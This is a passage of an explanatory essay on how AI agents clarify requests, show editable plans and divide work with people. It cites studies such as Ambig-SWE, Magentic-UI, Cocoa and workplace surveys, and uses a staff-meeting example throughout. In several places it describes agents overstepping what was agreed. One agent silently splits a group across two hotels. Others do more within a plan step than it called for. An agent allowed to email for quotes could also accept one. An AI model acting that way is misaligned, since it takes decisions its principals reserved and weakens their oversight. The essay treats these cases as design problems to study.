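Shaikh and colleagues traced part of the gap to training. Developers commonly train a model first on examples of instructions and good responses, then on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. The researchers put a small open model through both stages and tested it at ten points in each. The first stage did not change how closely the model's grounding acts matched people's, but the match got steadily worse during the second. A likely reason is that 18.4 percent of the rejected responses in the training data contained a question, compared with 13.8 percent of the preferred ones. Someone comparing two single replies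 may well prefer the one that attempts the task immediately, even if asking a question would have produced a better result three turns later.

Those models are now several generations old, and the people in the recordings were doing jobs in which asking questions is a professional skill. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, looked instead at conversations between people and chatbots. They analyzed logs from ChatGPT and Bing Chat users, along with conversations in which a person played the assistant. Their main result is that models were three times less likely than people to clarify. This compares chatbots, which clarified in 2 percent of their turns, with their users, who clarified in 6 percent but have a different role in the conversation. The people who played the assistant also clarified in only 2 percent of their turns, so the result is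 not evidence that a human assistant would have asked more.

The other contrasts are stronger. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the chatbots, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. The chatbots gave more than the user had asked for in 45 percent of their turns, and the human assistants in 5 percent. Early misunderstandings also predicted later ones. In the ChatGPT logs, users were dealing with a misunderstanding in 12 percent of opening turns, but in 30 percent of the turns right after such a turn. A difficult request could account for both misunderstandings, so this does not prove that the first caused the second.

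The same group built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening messages in those logs. Some, such as "I need to remove a heart", need a clarifying question before anyone could answer usefully, and others need none. Seven models averaged 23 percent, below the 33 percent expected from chance. They were right 96 percent of the time when no question was needed, but took the appropriate initiative in only 2 percent of the other cases. OpenAI's o3-mini, which produces a chain of reasoning before it replies, did no better than GPT-4o. But the scores depend on a debatable standard. The test messages were chosen by a model that predicted how users would continue, and it marked "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing clarification, though many people would be content with a general answer.

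An experiment with a checkable outcome avoids this difficulty. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 500 real reports of software problems and had a model rewrite each as a vague summary, without the details needed for a fix. An agent then tried to repair the software given the full report, only the summary, or the summary and a simulated user who knew the full report and would answer questions. The software's own tests determined whether the repair worked.

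When the instructions required agents to ask questions, the answers raised success rates by as much as 74 percent over the summary alone, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of its success rate with full reports. Without that requirement, the agents almost never asked. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each agent either a full report or a summary, and varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions. In the table, a question is "missed" if the agent had only the summary and did not ask, and "needless" if it had the full report and asked anyway.

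| Model | Missed, mild encouragement | Needless, mild encouragement | Missed, strong encouragement | Needless, strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

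Stronger encouragement made Llama ask about nearly everything, whether or not it had the full report. Sonnet 3.5 failed to ask necessary questions far less often, but it asked many more needless ones. Only Sonnet 4 improved substantially on both measures. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, though it repairs software about as well as Sonnet 4, so skill at a task does not guarantee the ability to judge when to ask.

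Good questions also took some preparation. The Sonnet models searched the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Sonnet 4 obtained nearly as much information as Qwen did when forced to ask, with four questions instead of six. Deepseek asked about details of the code that users often wouldn't know. An agent planning the staff meeting should likewise read the calendars before it asks about dates, and ask only what the manager alone can tell it, such as what the budget covers.

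These results probably overstate the agents' ability. The summaries left out more than real vague reports usually do, which should make the gaps easier to notice, and the simulated user was always available and cooperative.

A user may also supply the missing details later without being asked. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by splitting complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed at most one per turn. For example, a problem about how long someone needs to make 60 snowballs became an opening question followed by separate messages giving the rate of production, the target and the rate of melting. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, including writing code and database queries, performance was lower than when the whole instruction was given at once. The abstract gives the average drop as 39 percent, while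 the introduction describes a fall from 90 to 65 percent.

Performance fell mostly because the models became less reliable, with a wider gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task, and less because their best attempts got worse. The models tended to fill gaps with assumptions, offer a complete answer too early, and then keep relying on it after new information had contradicted it. This is a failure of repair in Clark and Brennan's sense. If the manager mentions in the fourth message that the budget includes travel, such an agent may keep the expensive hotel from its first plan. Starting again with all the requirements in one message would then help.

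Some evidence suggests that the gap has narrowed. With mild encouragement, Sonnet 3.5 missed 81 percent of the questions it should have asked, and its successor missed 44 percent. But the newest models in these experiments date from 2025, so the results may not hold for agents built on the models of late 2026. Research has since turned to what agents should ask about. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much different kinds of missing information affect success at software tasks, and uses the results to design training for clarifying questions.

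### When a question is worth its cost

Using an agent that asked about every uncertainty would be nearly as much work as doing the job by hand. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz treated the choice between asking and acting as a calculation. His program, LookOut, read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

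Horvitz gave each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the service, the expected utilities of acting and of doing nothing are:

EU(act) = *p* × u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, unwanted)

EU(nothing) = *p* × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(nothing, unwanted)

The expected utility of asking is calculated with a similar formula, and the program chooses whichever option has the highest expected utility. A question usually annoys people less than an unwanted action does, but takes longer than carrying out a wanted one. Asking therefore tends to be the best option when the probability that the user wants the action is in the middle of the range. This gives two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one.

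The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted appointment window is worse for someone concentrating on other work, so the program should be surer before it opens one. Failing to help is worse for a user in a hurry, so the program should then act on less evidence. LookOut could also do less when it was unsure. If it could not work out the day of a meeting, it displayed the most likely week instead of guessing the day.

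The manager has already asked for help, so doing nothing is no longer a sensible option and the agent has to choose between guessing and asking. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that it has misread what the budget covers, and that a wrong guess would take 20 minutes to redo. The expected loss from guessing is 0.30 × 20 = 6 minutes. If a question costs the manager 1 minute and the answer settles the matter, asking saves 5 minutes on average. In general, the agent should ask when

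*p* × (cost of redoing the work) > (cost of the question),

where *p* is now the chance that the guess is wrong. With these costs, asking pays whenever *p* is above 1/20, or 5 percent.

The agent has to use its own estimate of *p*, which may be wrong. The table gives the result for several combinations, in minutes.

| True chance of a wrong guess | Agent's estimate | What the agent does | Expected cost | Cost of the better choice |
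|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | Asks | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 10% | Asks | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 2% | Guesses | 6 | 1 |
| 2% | 30% | Asks | 1 | 0.4 |

An estimate of 10 percent is badly wrong but does no harm, because it is still above the threshold and the agent asks anyway. With an estimate of 2 percent, the agent does not ask, and the manager loses 5 minutes on average. Asking when the agent would almost certainly have guessed correctly wastes only 0.6 minutes. On a single point, then, too much confidence wastes much more time than too little. But the small losses add up, since ten such questions would take 10 minutes to prevent an expected loss of 4.

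Whether the agent should ask or guess can depend on how long a reply would take and how much a wrong guess would lose. If the manager is in meetings all morning and waiting for a reply would take 10 minutes, it is better to guess, or to work on something that does not depend on the answer. If the guess would commit the manager to a nonrefundable deposit, the loss from a wrong guess is much greater than 20 minutes. Redoing the work also tends to take longer as the task goes on, because later steps build on the guess. A question about the budget is much more useful before the agent chooses a hotel than after it has sent 30 invitations.

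Horvitz's rule also explains why telling an agent to ask more has mixed results. The instruction can lower the agent's threshold for asking without improving the estimate it compares with that threshold. Llama's habit of asking nearly every time looks like an example. Shaikh and colleagues found something similar in 2023 when they told GPT-3.5 to use more grounding acts. In the emotional support sessions, its follow-up questions rose from 11 to 42 percent of messages, well above the human rate of 28 percent, and still often came in the wrong places.

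A separate model can provide a better estimate. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to predict from a user's message whether trouble would follow, and used it to decide when to tell another model to ask for clarification. This raised a small Llama model's score on RIFTS to 54 percent, higher than any of the larger models. The predictor was only modestly accurate in general, scoring 0.61 on a measure where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The test also favored it, because predictors of the same kind had selected the test messages.

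LookOut had an easier problem than any of these systems because it estimated the probability of only one goal, scheduling. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 emails sorted by whether they were relevant to that goal. But nobody can list in advance everything the manager might mean by a good staff meeting. An agent can use the rule to weigh a doubt it has already identified, but not to discover that it should have had one about Friday nights.

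### Sounding as if it has understood

An agent may also make the manager think that no question is necessary. Shaikh and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots produced more acknowledgments than people did, and warned that these create a false sense of understanding. Their 2023 study had found fewer in generated messages than in human ones, but it counted only messages that did nothing except acknowledge, such as "I see". The 2025 study also counted openings like "I can help you write a story", which repeat part of the request before the answer begins.

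Suppose the agent replies, "Great, I'll plan a two-day staff meeting for 30 people within your $20,000 budget." Every detail is correct, but the manager still does not know whether the agent thinks the budget includes travel. Repeating the request shows only that the agent received the words correctly. That is enough for a telephone number, but confirming intent requires the other technique that Clark and Brennan describe, in which listeners give their own description. The agent could write, "I'm taking the $20,000 to include travel, and I'm looking for somewhere everyone can stay together, since you want the two offices to mix." The manager can then see whether either point is wrong.

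A restatement can cause less delay than a question, because the agent can continue with steps that are easy to undo while the manager reads it. It can also reveal an assumption that the agent would have judged too safe to ask about. The agent must pick out the assumptions that matter, since the manager could miss the one about travel in a list of thirty. If the manager says nothing, they may agree or may not have read the message yet. Silence would be weak evidence under Clark and Brennan's account of conversation, so the agent should still ask directly about an assumption that would have serious consequences if wrong.

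A restatement that the manager has confirmed is only text in the agent's context, and the agent may not act on it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Qwen 3 Coder would get the location of a faulty file from the user and then search the code for it anyway. Bansal and colleagues point out more generally that stating a goal does little good if the agent misunderstands or ignores it, so the user needs some way to check. A plan that the manager can read and edit before work starts allows a more specific check than a restatement, because it shows both how the agent has interpreted the budget and what it intends to do about it.

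## Showing and agreeing the plan before work starts

A plan preview is a plan that the agent displays before it acts. For the staff meeting, it might look like this:

1. Find two days in October when most of the 30 people are free.
2. Find a venue for up to $20,000 where everyone can sleep.
3. Reserve the venue.
4. Buy train tickets and charge them to the travel account.
5. Send the invitations.

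The fourth step shows that the agent has misunderstood the budget as excluding travel. The manager can correct this by changing a few words before the agent reserves a hotel for $19,000. The manager can also compare the preview with the agent's later actions. If the agent starts asking for quotes from conference centers without bedrooms, it has departed from step 2. A preview is less helpful for catching omissions. Nothing in this plan rules out a Friday night, and the manager would have to notice that the condition is missing.

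AI researchers Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus developed the theory of SharedPlans in the 1990s to explain what makes a plan shared, extending earlier work by Grosz and Candace Sidner. In their account, a shared plan requires more than each person intending to do part of the task. The group's members also have to agree on a way of doing it, which the theory calls a recipe, and be committed to the group's success. For each step, they need to believe that someone able to do it has taken it on. The plan can be partial at first if they are committed to filling the gaps as they go. A manager who clicks "accept" has agreed to a recipe, but neither that click nor confirming a restatement commits the agent to following it.

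### From a request to an accepted plan

In co-planning, the user can edit the plan as well as read it. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and works with files. They built it partly to try out answers to the twelve communication challenges that Bansal and colleagues had listed a year earlier. One model, the Orchestrator, plans the task with the user and directs other agents that carry it out:

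1. If the request is unclear, the Orchestrator asks a question.
2. It writes a list of steps in plain language, each with a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it.
3. The user edits the steps directly or comments on them in the chat, and the Orchestrator produces an updated plan.
4. Work begins only when the user presses "Accept" or types the word.
5. During the work, the Orchestrator keeps checking whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still holds. If it needs a new plan, the user has to accept that one too.

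A progress bar shows how many steps are complete. The system also has action guards that stop it before risky actions, and controls that let users take over its browser. Its developers tested it with both simulated and real users.

Mozannar and colleagues considered writing plans as computer programs, which can express almost any procedure, but chose plain language because more people can read it. They expected users to contribute knowledge that the agent would not ask for. For example, if a user wants a charger for a Surface laptop, the agent might plan to look on Amazon. The request is clear, so the agent has no reason to ask anything, but a user who knows that only Microsoft's site sells the official charger can correct the plan.

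Twelve people tried the system for about an hour each. They ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes in a file, and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Their answers gave a usability score of 74.58 out of 100, somewhat above the 68 that researchers often treat as average. Only five of the twelve (41.7 percent) agreed that they would like to use the system frequently.

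Seven of the twelve participants edited plans before execution, usually to add personal preferences, and several said that articulating a plan was easy. Five found the plans wordy, with several ideas packed into one step. Four said that the agent followed plans faithfully, but three complained that it did not adopt their changes, and one of these said it seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do". The study had no comparison group, so it is better evidence of what people did with an editable plan than of whether the plan improved their results.

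Co-planning in Magentic-UI does not appear to come from the theory of SharedPlans. Mozannar and colleagues cite Grosz and Kraus in a long list of works on multi-agent systems, not where they explain co-planning.

### Trusting a plan that looks right

In a larger experiment, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether involving people improves results and helps them judge when to trust an agent. The 248 participants were given six everyday tasks and an agent built on GPT-3.5, already an old model at the time. The agent wrote a plan, then turned each main step into one simulated action, such as a bank transfer.

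Each person worked under one of four conditions. Some could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action during execution, and some could do both. The rest had to accept the agent's output. The researchers scored every plan from 1 to 5 and checked whether the final result was correct. They also asked people whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Trust counted as "calibrated" if someone trusted a plan with a score of 5 or distrusted one with a lower score. A similar measure compared people's trust in the execution with its result.

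The table shows the percentage of correct results in each condition. The trust column, calculated from the published calibration scores, covers the two groups who could not edit the plan.

| Task | Score of the agent's plan | Trusted the plan | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 80–89% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 79–89% | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
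| TV repair booking | 3 | 90–97% | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm setting | 5 | 94–97% | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flight booking | 5 | 84–87% | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

People trusted the flawed plans about as often as the good ones. In the currency task, the agent had to buy euros and then sell dollars. Its plan listed both actions in a sensible order but put them under a single main step. Each main step allows only one action, so the agent bought the euros and never sold the dollars. A tutorial had explained this rule, but few of the people who could edit the plan fixed it.

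Editing improved the currency plan slightly, from a score of 2.0 to about 2.3. It made the TV repair plan and all three plans that had started out perfect worse, and it significantly reduced the number of correct results in the alarm task. Involvement in execution helped most with the trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the agent often chose an itinerary that broke the user's requirements. People checking its actions could catch this. Averaged over all six tasks, the differences in correct results were not statistically significant.

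Neither kind of involvement improved calibration, which stayed at 50 or 51 percent for plans and between 64 and 66 percent for execution. Involvement increased people's workload. Those who edited plans found the work more mentally demanding and more frustrating, and were less confident in the plans.

He and colleagues suggest that people misplaced their trust because the plans were clearly structured and looked plausible. The currency task fits this explanation well, but the credit card task fits less clearly. Its plan scored only 3 but led to a correct result 78 percent of the time without help. People who trusted it were usually right about the outcome, though He and colleagues counted their trust as misplaced. By contrast, the plan for Japan scored 5, but the agent working alone succeeded only 6 percent of the time. People apparently could not tell from a plan's text how its execution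 would turn out. All the flawed plans belonged to the three riskier tasks, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of risk and plan quality.

### Changing the plan after work has begun

In that experiment, people who discovered a missing step during execution could not go back and add it. One participant suggested planning, testing, observing the result and then returning to the plan. Cocoa, a document editor for scientists with a built-in agent, supports this way of working. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Cocoa*, modeled it on computational notebooks, in which programmers run a piece of code, look at the output and revise the code before continuing. (Feng also led the work on five levels of autonomy.)

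In Cocoa, a scientist highlights a question in their project notes and chooses one of several plans that the agent proposes. The plan becomes a list in the document, and the scientist can reword, add or delete steps, or do a step themselves. They can then run the plan one step at a time. After a search for papers, for instance, they might remove the irrelevant ones and change the next step before letting the agent continue. If later steps no longer make sense after an edit, Cocoa replaces them.

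Sixteen researchers used Cocoa for one question from their own work and an ordinary chat window with the same agent for another. They rated how easily they could steer Cocoa at a median of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for the chat, and nobody rated Cocoa lower than the chat. Neither ease of use nor the usefulness of the results differed significantly. The researchers spent 34 percent of the session passively inspecting output with Cocoa, compared with 54 percent with the chat. They edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed. The chat showed no editable plan, so the study cannot separate the benefit of seeing a plan from the benefit of changing it midway.

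Seven of the sixteen researchers then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects. In the lab they had assigned most steps to the agent, partly to see what it could do, but during the week they kept more steps for themselves, such as developing arguments and reading papers closely. They also treated finished steps as checkpoints. One participant kept the papers from an earlier search and reworked only the step that followed. These plans were partial in Grosz and Kraus's sense, because the researchers filled in later parts as they learned what they wanted.

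### Plan modes in current products

By 2026, plan previews had become a standard feature of coding agents, usually called "plan mode". According to xAI's documentation page *Plan Mode*, the company's coding agent explores the existing code and drafts a plan for approval before editing anything. The page recommends the mode for unclear requirements and large restructurings, but not for obvious fixes. The agent can also switch to plan mode by itself when a task looks ambiguous.

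In Claude Code, plan mode is one of several permission modes, which Anthropic describes as the baseline for whether the agent asks before acting. A user who approves a plan also chooses whether to let the agent carry on automatically or to review each edit. How closely to supervise the work is a separate decision from whether the plan is good, and a user who is happy with the plan may give it little thought.

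Research agents in 2025 gave users less input. Google's Deep Research could rewrite its plan in response to a comment, and OpenAI's Deep Research asked clarifying questions. But according to Feng and colleagues, users of these products could not take part once the research had started.

Microsoft has added a plan mode to Copilot in Excel. In the study behind it, *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 24 people did one spreadsheet task with a prototype of Plan Mode and a similar task with an agent that started work immediately. The prototype asked clarifying questions, then showed a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps. Users could edit the steps in place or run only the first few, which most of the coding agents the researchers surveyed in June 2026 did not allow.

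Plan Mode led participants to state their requirements earlier. Only 14 percent of requirements came after the agent had begun changing the spreadsheet, compared with 41 percent without Plan Mode. Most of this shift came from the agent's clarifying questions. Participants answered 88 of the 99 it asked. Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan they saw, and only 2 edited it in the plan pane, though 14 said they liked being able to.

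The finished spreadsheets were similar, and nearly everyone was satisfied with both. Plan Mode took longer, averaging 10.4 minutes compared with 8.8. Participants still preferred it, especially for building a spreadsheet from scratch, and Kumar and colleagues argue that a sense of control has value even when people do not use the controls. If they are right, people's liking for a plan mode is poor evidence that they are checking the plans. Redoing a small spreadsheet is quick, so correcting the plan early could save little time on these tasks. It could save much more on a task that runs for hours.

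### Where an accepted plan goes wrong

An agent can depart from its plan while appearing to follow it. In Magentic-UI, one step may involve many actions, and the agent carrying it out can change its approach after an error without going back to the Orchestrator. Mozannar and colleagues often found that agents did more within a step than its description called for.

Suppose the office manager corrects the budget, changes step 3 to "Reserve rooms for 30 people at the lake hotel", and accepts the plan. When the agent reaches that step, the hotel has only 22 rooms left. The agent reserves all of them and puts the other eight people in an inn four miles away. Everyone has a room and the total is within budget, so the agent marks the step complete. The manager wanted two newly merged offices to get to know each other, and would rather have changed the dates than split the group. The agent treated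 the shortage as a detail of step 3, so it never proposed a new plan for the manager to reject.

The manager could have prevented this by adding a sentence to the step: "If there are fewer than 30 rooms, try the following week, and don't split the group." A list in plain language can include a condition like this, but it cannot easily show what else would change as a result. For example, different dates may mean different trains, and a venue in the city would need no coaches. Magentic-UI's plans have no branches or parallel steps. Cocoa's plans are also linear, and replanning replaces the old steps, though some participants wanted to keep them for reference.

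*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) draws the plan as a graph instead. In its prototype, AMBIPOM, each box is a subtask, and a line between two boxes means that one needs the other's output. For the staff meeting, the manager could see that the coaches depend on the venue but the invitation list does not. The graph shows which steps can run in parallel, but its lines do not show choices, such as what to do if the hotel is full.

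Seeing these connections matters because correcting one step can require changes elsewhere. The same researchers damaged working plans for math problems, then had a model repair them from written feedback. When a step was missing, the repaired plans gave the right answer 86 percent of the time if the model rewrote the whole plan, but only 13 percent if it rewrote just the part the feedback concerned, without seeing the rest. A manager who changes the venue should check the travel steps again, even if the agent has updated the plan.

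Checking plans takes effort, and people do less of it as they tire. Ten of the 13 people who tried AMBIPOM preferred to inspect a plan thoroughly before running it, but later in their sessions they increasingly accepted plausible output without checking. The participants worked at an industrial research lab, used language models daily and said they usually verified the results. Mozannar and colleagues warn that editing may become too much work as plans grow longer. They suggest plans with several levels of detail, or marking the steps that need the user's attention. In the staff meeting example, the agent could mark the budget and the rule against splitting the group, and let the manager choose whether to open the wording of the invitations.

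## Dividing the work between person and agent

Somebody has to decide who does each step of a plan. Human factors researchers call this function allocation, and they began by comparing what people and machines do best. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts led a report on air traffic control that made eleven such comparisons. For example, people were better at improvising, exercising judgment and noticing faint signals, while machines were better at working quickly, repeating routine tasks and doing several things at once. Later researchers nicknamed this approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Critics have attacked Fitts's list since it was published, but *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* defends it as a simple and adequate approximation.

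Comparing the abilities of people and machines leaves out the work that dividing a job creates. *Requirements for effective function allocation* points out that people and machines who share a job also have to coordinate, and that each must be able to handle all its duties together, including coordination. If the agent emails hotels while the office manager phones them, each needs to know what the other has heard, or they may ask one hotel about two different sets of dates. Roth, Sushereba and Militello (2019) reviewed methods that go beyond lists of abilities and levels of automation. They advise designers to compare several divisions and to consider how the team would perform when something unexpected happens.

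Researchers also wanted the division to change during the work. The National Academies distinguish adaptable automation, which a person adjusts while it is running, from adaptive automation, which adjusts itself, for instance in response to the person's performance. Lachter and colleagues preferred the adaptable kind because they expected it to help operators keep track of the situation.

### Calling a play

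Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman borrowed a solution from team sports. A coach calls a play by name, and trained players know most of what it involves and work out the rest. Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, describes a prototype of their Playbook for planning missions with uncrewed combat aircraft:

1. The operator chooses a type of mission, such as "airfield denial".
2. The software already represents this mission as an approach, an attack and a return. It needs four more details from the operator: the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point.
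3. The operator can leave everything else to the software, or open any part of the mission and specify it further, for example by requiring the aircraft to approach in formation.
4. The software completes the plan, or reports that it can't. The targets might be too far away for the aircraft's fuel, for instance.

Each time operators planned for several aircraft, they could produce a workable plan with as few as five selections or spend much longer on the details. This flexibility depended on a shared task model, a hierarchy of tasks and subtasks that meant the same thing to the operator and the software. In *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, Miller and Parasuraman treat such a model as a requirement for delegation.

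Miller lists five things a supervisor can give a subordinate: a goal, a plan, things to avoid, things to include, and priorities. The subordinate must comply with the first four if possible and report if it can't. The prototype handled only plans and things to include. The manager can give an LLM agent all five in one message: get the two offices acquainted, follow these steps, avoid Friday night, include a group dinner, and put cost before distance. But the manager and the agent have no shared model of what arranging a staff meeting involves, so neither can be sure the agent will recognize when it has failed to comply.

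NASA's simulated ground station used the same approach. Brandt, Lachter and colleagues report in *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* that it had 13 plays. Calling one for a medical emergency brought up a checklist with the operator's tasks in white and the automation's in blue. Calling the play also made the route planner give extra weight to medical care and flying time. In one example, the planner recommended Cheyenne over Denver. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but its trauma center was farther from the airport.

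The study had only six participants, four airline dispatchers and two pilots. They rated the checklist 8.67 out of 9 and were more confident in their choice of airport with the teaming tools than without them (7.83 compared with 6.33). Operators could choose among 13 divisions of labor, but each was fixed, and the plays had no branches. Lachter and colleagues concluded that roles needed to be more flexible.

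### Agreeing the conditions in advance

A working agreement sets out goals, procedures and responsibilities before the work starts, so that people and automation can act on it quickly. Gutzwiller, Espinosa and colleagues (2017) published a design pattern for such agreements. In *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, Shively, Lachter and colleagues compare these agreements to the standard procedures that let airline pilots who have never met fly together.

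Responsibility under an agreement can depend on conditions. The automation might follow a route by itself until it detects a hazard, then need the operator's confirmation to continue. An agreement can also specify when the automation should propose a change. If it proposed a new route whenever the wind shifted, the crew would soon ignore its proposals, so the agreement might allow one only when the saving exceeds a set amount. Shively describes three settings for what the software does with a solution: carry it out and inform the operator, carry it out unless the operator objects, or offer several options. As the automation improves and people come to trust it, an organization can change the setting without redesigning the task.

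Human crews also move work around under pressure. In an emergency, a captain may give the first officer both the flying and the radio, which two pilots normally divide, to have time for a checklist. Shively and colleagues thought that automation could take on work in a similar way. But they noted that the system would have to detect that the pilot was overloaded and then announce that it had taken over a task, which could distract the already overloaded pilot. They suggested letting the pilot decide when to shift work, using a button, dial or spoken command.

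Lachter and colleagues say that plays move negotiation to less time-critical periods, but these systems negotiate only in a loose sense. In the ground station, the operator changed some weights and the planner recalculated, but the software never negotiated its own share of the work. The Playbook comes closer when it reports that a plan is impossible, because the operator then has to reconsider.

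### What LLM agents offer

Users of LLM agents can divide the work in several ways. Cocoa's users can take any step of a plan themselves, and Magentic-UI's Orchestrator can hand a step to the user. Many coding agents also read a standing instruction file, which contains rules and preferences in text and is added to the context by the harness at the start of each session. Permission settings are rules the harness checks before it runs a tool. The table compares these arrangements with the older ones.

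| Arrangement | Who sets the division | How the other party can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Playbook | The operator, using plays that designers wrote | The software reports that the plan is impossible |
| Working agreement | People, before the work | The automation speaks up under agreed conditions |
| Steps assigned in Cocoa | The user | The agent revises later steps to fit |
| Step handed over in Magentic-UI | The Orchestrator, in a plan the user accepts | The user edits the plan |
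| Standing instruction file | The user or their organization | The agent can object only in a message |
| Permission settings | The user or their organization | The agent can only request an exception, if the harness allows one |

Magentic-UI's arrangement is the closest to negotiation, since the agent proposes a division of the work, the user changes it, and the agent produces a new plan. In the other arrangements, one side sets the division, which may be reasonable. Cila (2022), in *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, bases her account of collaboration on the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman and holds that collaborators must agree on who will do what. But Bratman was describing small groups of equals, and deliberately left out activities in which some people have authority over others. An office manager is entitled to make the final decision. If the agent has no say at all, though,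 the manager may assign it a step that it can't do well and find out only afterwards.

Instruction files and permission settings also fail in different ways. The model may overlook a line in a file, such as "leave payments to me". If the harness blocks the payment tool, the agent can't use it, whatever the model produces. But permission to use a tool usually covers everything the tool can do. If a manager lets the agent send email to request quotes, the agent can also accept a quote by email.

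Users who set none of these things have still divided the work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) observes that a vague instruction gives the agent the task and considerable authority over how to do it. If the manager doesn't say who chooses the hotel, the agent will probably choose it.

### Which work people want to keep

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The workers rated how much they wanted 844 tasks from their own jobs automated, on a five-point scale, and 52 AI experts judged how capable agents were of doing the same tasks. The workers' average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1 percent of all tasks, but for only 17.1 percent of those in arts, design and media. Only about 7 percent of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6 percent averaged 2 or less. The most common reason for wanting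 automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

Shao and colleagues also introduced a Human Agency Scale, which describes how much a task needs a person:

- H1: the agent handles the task alone.
- H2: the agent needs a little human input to do its best work.
- H3: person and agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the agent can't complete the task without human input.
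- H5: the agent can't function without continuous human involvement.

In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers chose H3 most often. Workers and experts chose the same level for only 26.9 percent of tasks, and workers chose a higher level than experts for 47.5 percent. The experts placed 16 occupations mostly at H1, including travel agents, whose work is similar to arranging a staff meeting.

Shao and colleagues call the workers' answers their desired level, but workers were asked how much collaboration would be *needed* to complete the task effectively. A worker might be glad to hand over a task entirely and still expect the agent to get it wrong, so some of the gap between workers and experts may come from different beliefs about what agents can do. The experts were judging the agents of early 2025, and they agreed with one another only moderately, scoring 0.51 on a measure where 1 is perfect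 agreement and 0 is chance. A single level also doesn't show who does which part. At H3, the manager could choose the hotel and leave the trains to the agent, or the reverse.

A newer survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), asked 289 US adults about 45 tasks from work and everyday life, nine per person. People were more willing to delegate communication and travel than professional work or matters of physical and mental health. They wanted more automation when they trusted the agent, expected to save money or had already used AI for the task, and less when they worried that their lives would become less fulfilling. Privacy concerns were not independently associated with how much automation they wanted. The staff meeting involves travel, communication and professional work, so these averages give the manager little guidance about the job as a whole.

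Wheeler and colleagues also asked people how they wanted the AI to do the task. They concluded that people often favored "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person stays involved or keeps the final say. People asked the AI to act or produce the result in 48 percent of the answers, and asked for help or suggestions in 66 percent (an answer could include both). They explicitly kept the right to review, approve or decide in only 8.8 percent. The others may have taken that right for granted, in which case designers can't rely on users to state it unprompted.

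### A written agreement for the staff meeting

The manager and the agent could begin with a short written agreement:

| Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|
| The agent, alone | Compares calendars, searches for venues, emails hotels for quotes and places free holds on rooms |
| The agent proposes and the manager decides | Dates, venue, travel and every payment |
| The manager | Plans how to mix the two offices, telephones hotels, and answers staff who raise health or family matters |

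It also needs terms for changing the division. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, list events that should make someone reconsider who does what. Some come from outside, such as a change in the task or in prices. Others concern the party doing the work, which may fall behind, overspend, fail a check or stop responding. For the staff meeting, the terms might be:

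- If a hotel has fewer than 30 rooms, the agent stops placing holds there and proposes two alternatives.
- If a hotel has not answered an email within two working days, the manager telephones.
- If a reply from a member of staff mentions health or family, the agent forwards it to the manager without answering.
- Once the manager has approved ten train tickets without a change, the agent may buy the rest by itself, at up to $80 each.
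- If total spending passes $18,000, the agent goes back to proposing every purchase.

The harness could enforce the two spending rules if the payment tool kept a count and a running total. The rule about health and family depends on the model recognizing such a message, so the manager should check some of the replies that the agent didn't forward.

Under these terms, the agent does not gain authority when the manager is busy. A pilot's overload can be a good reason to move work to the automation, since someone or something has to keep flying the aircraft. But a hotel deposit can usually wait a day, and paying the wrong one could lose thousands of dollars. If a room hold is about to expire, the agent can ask the hotel to extend it.

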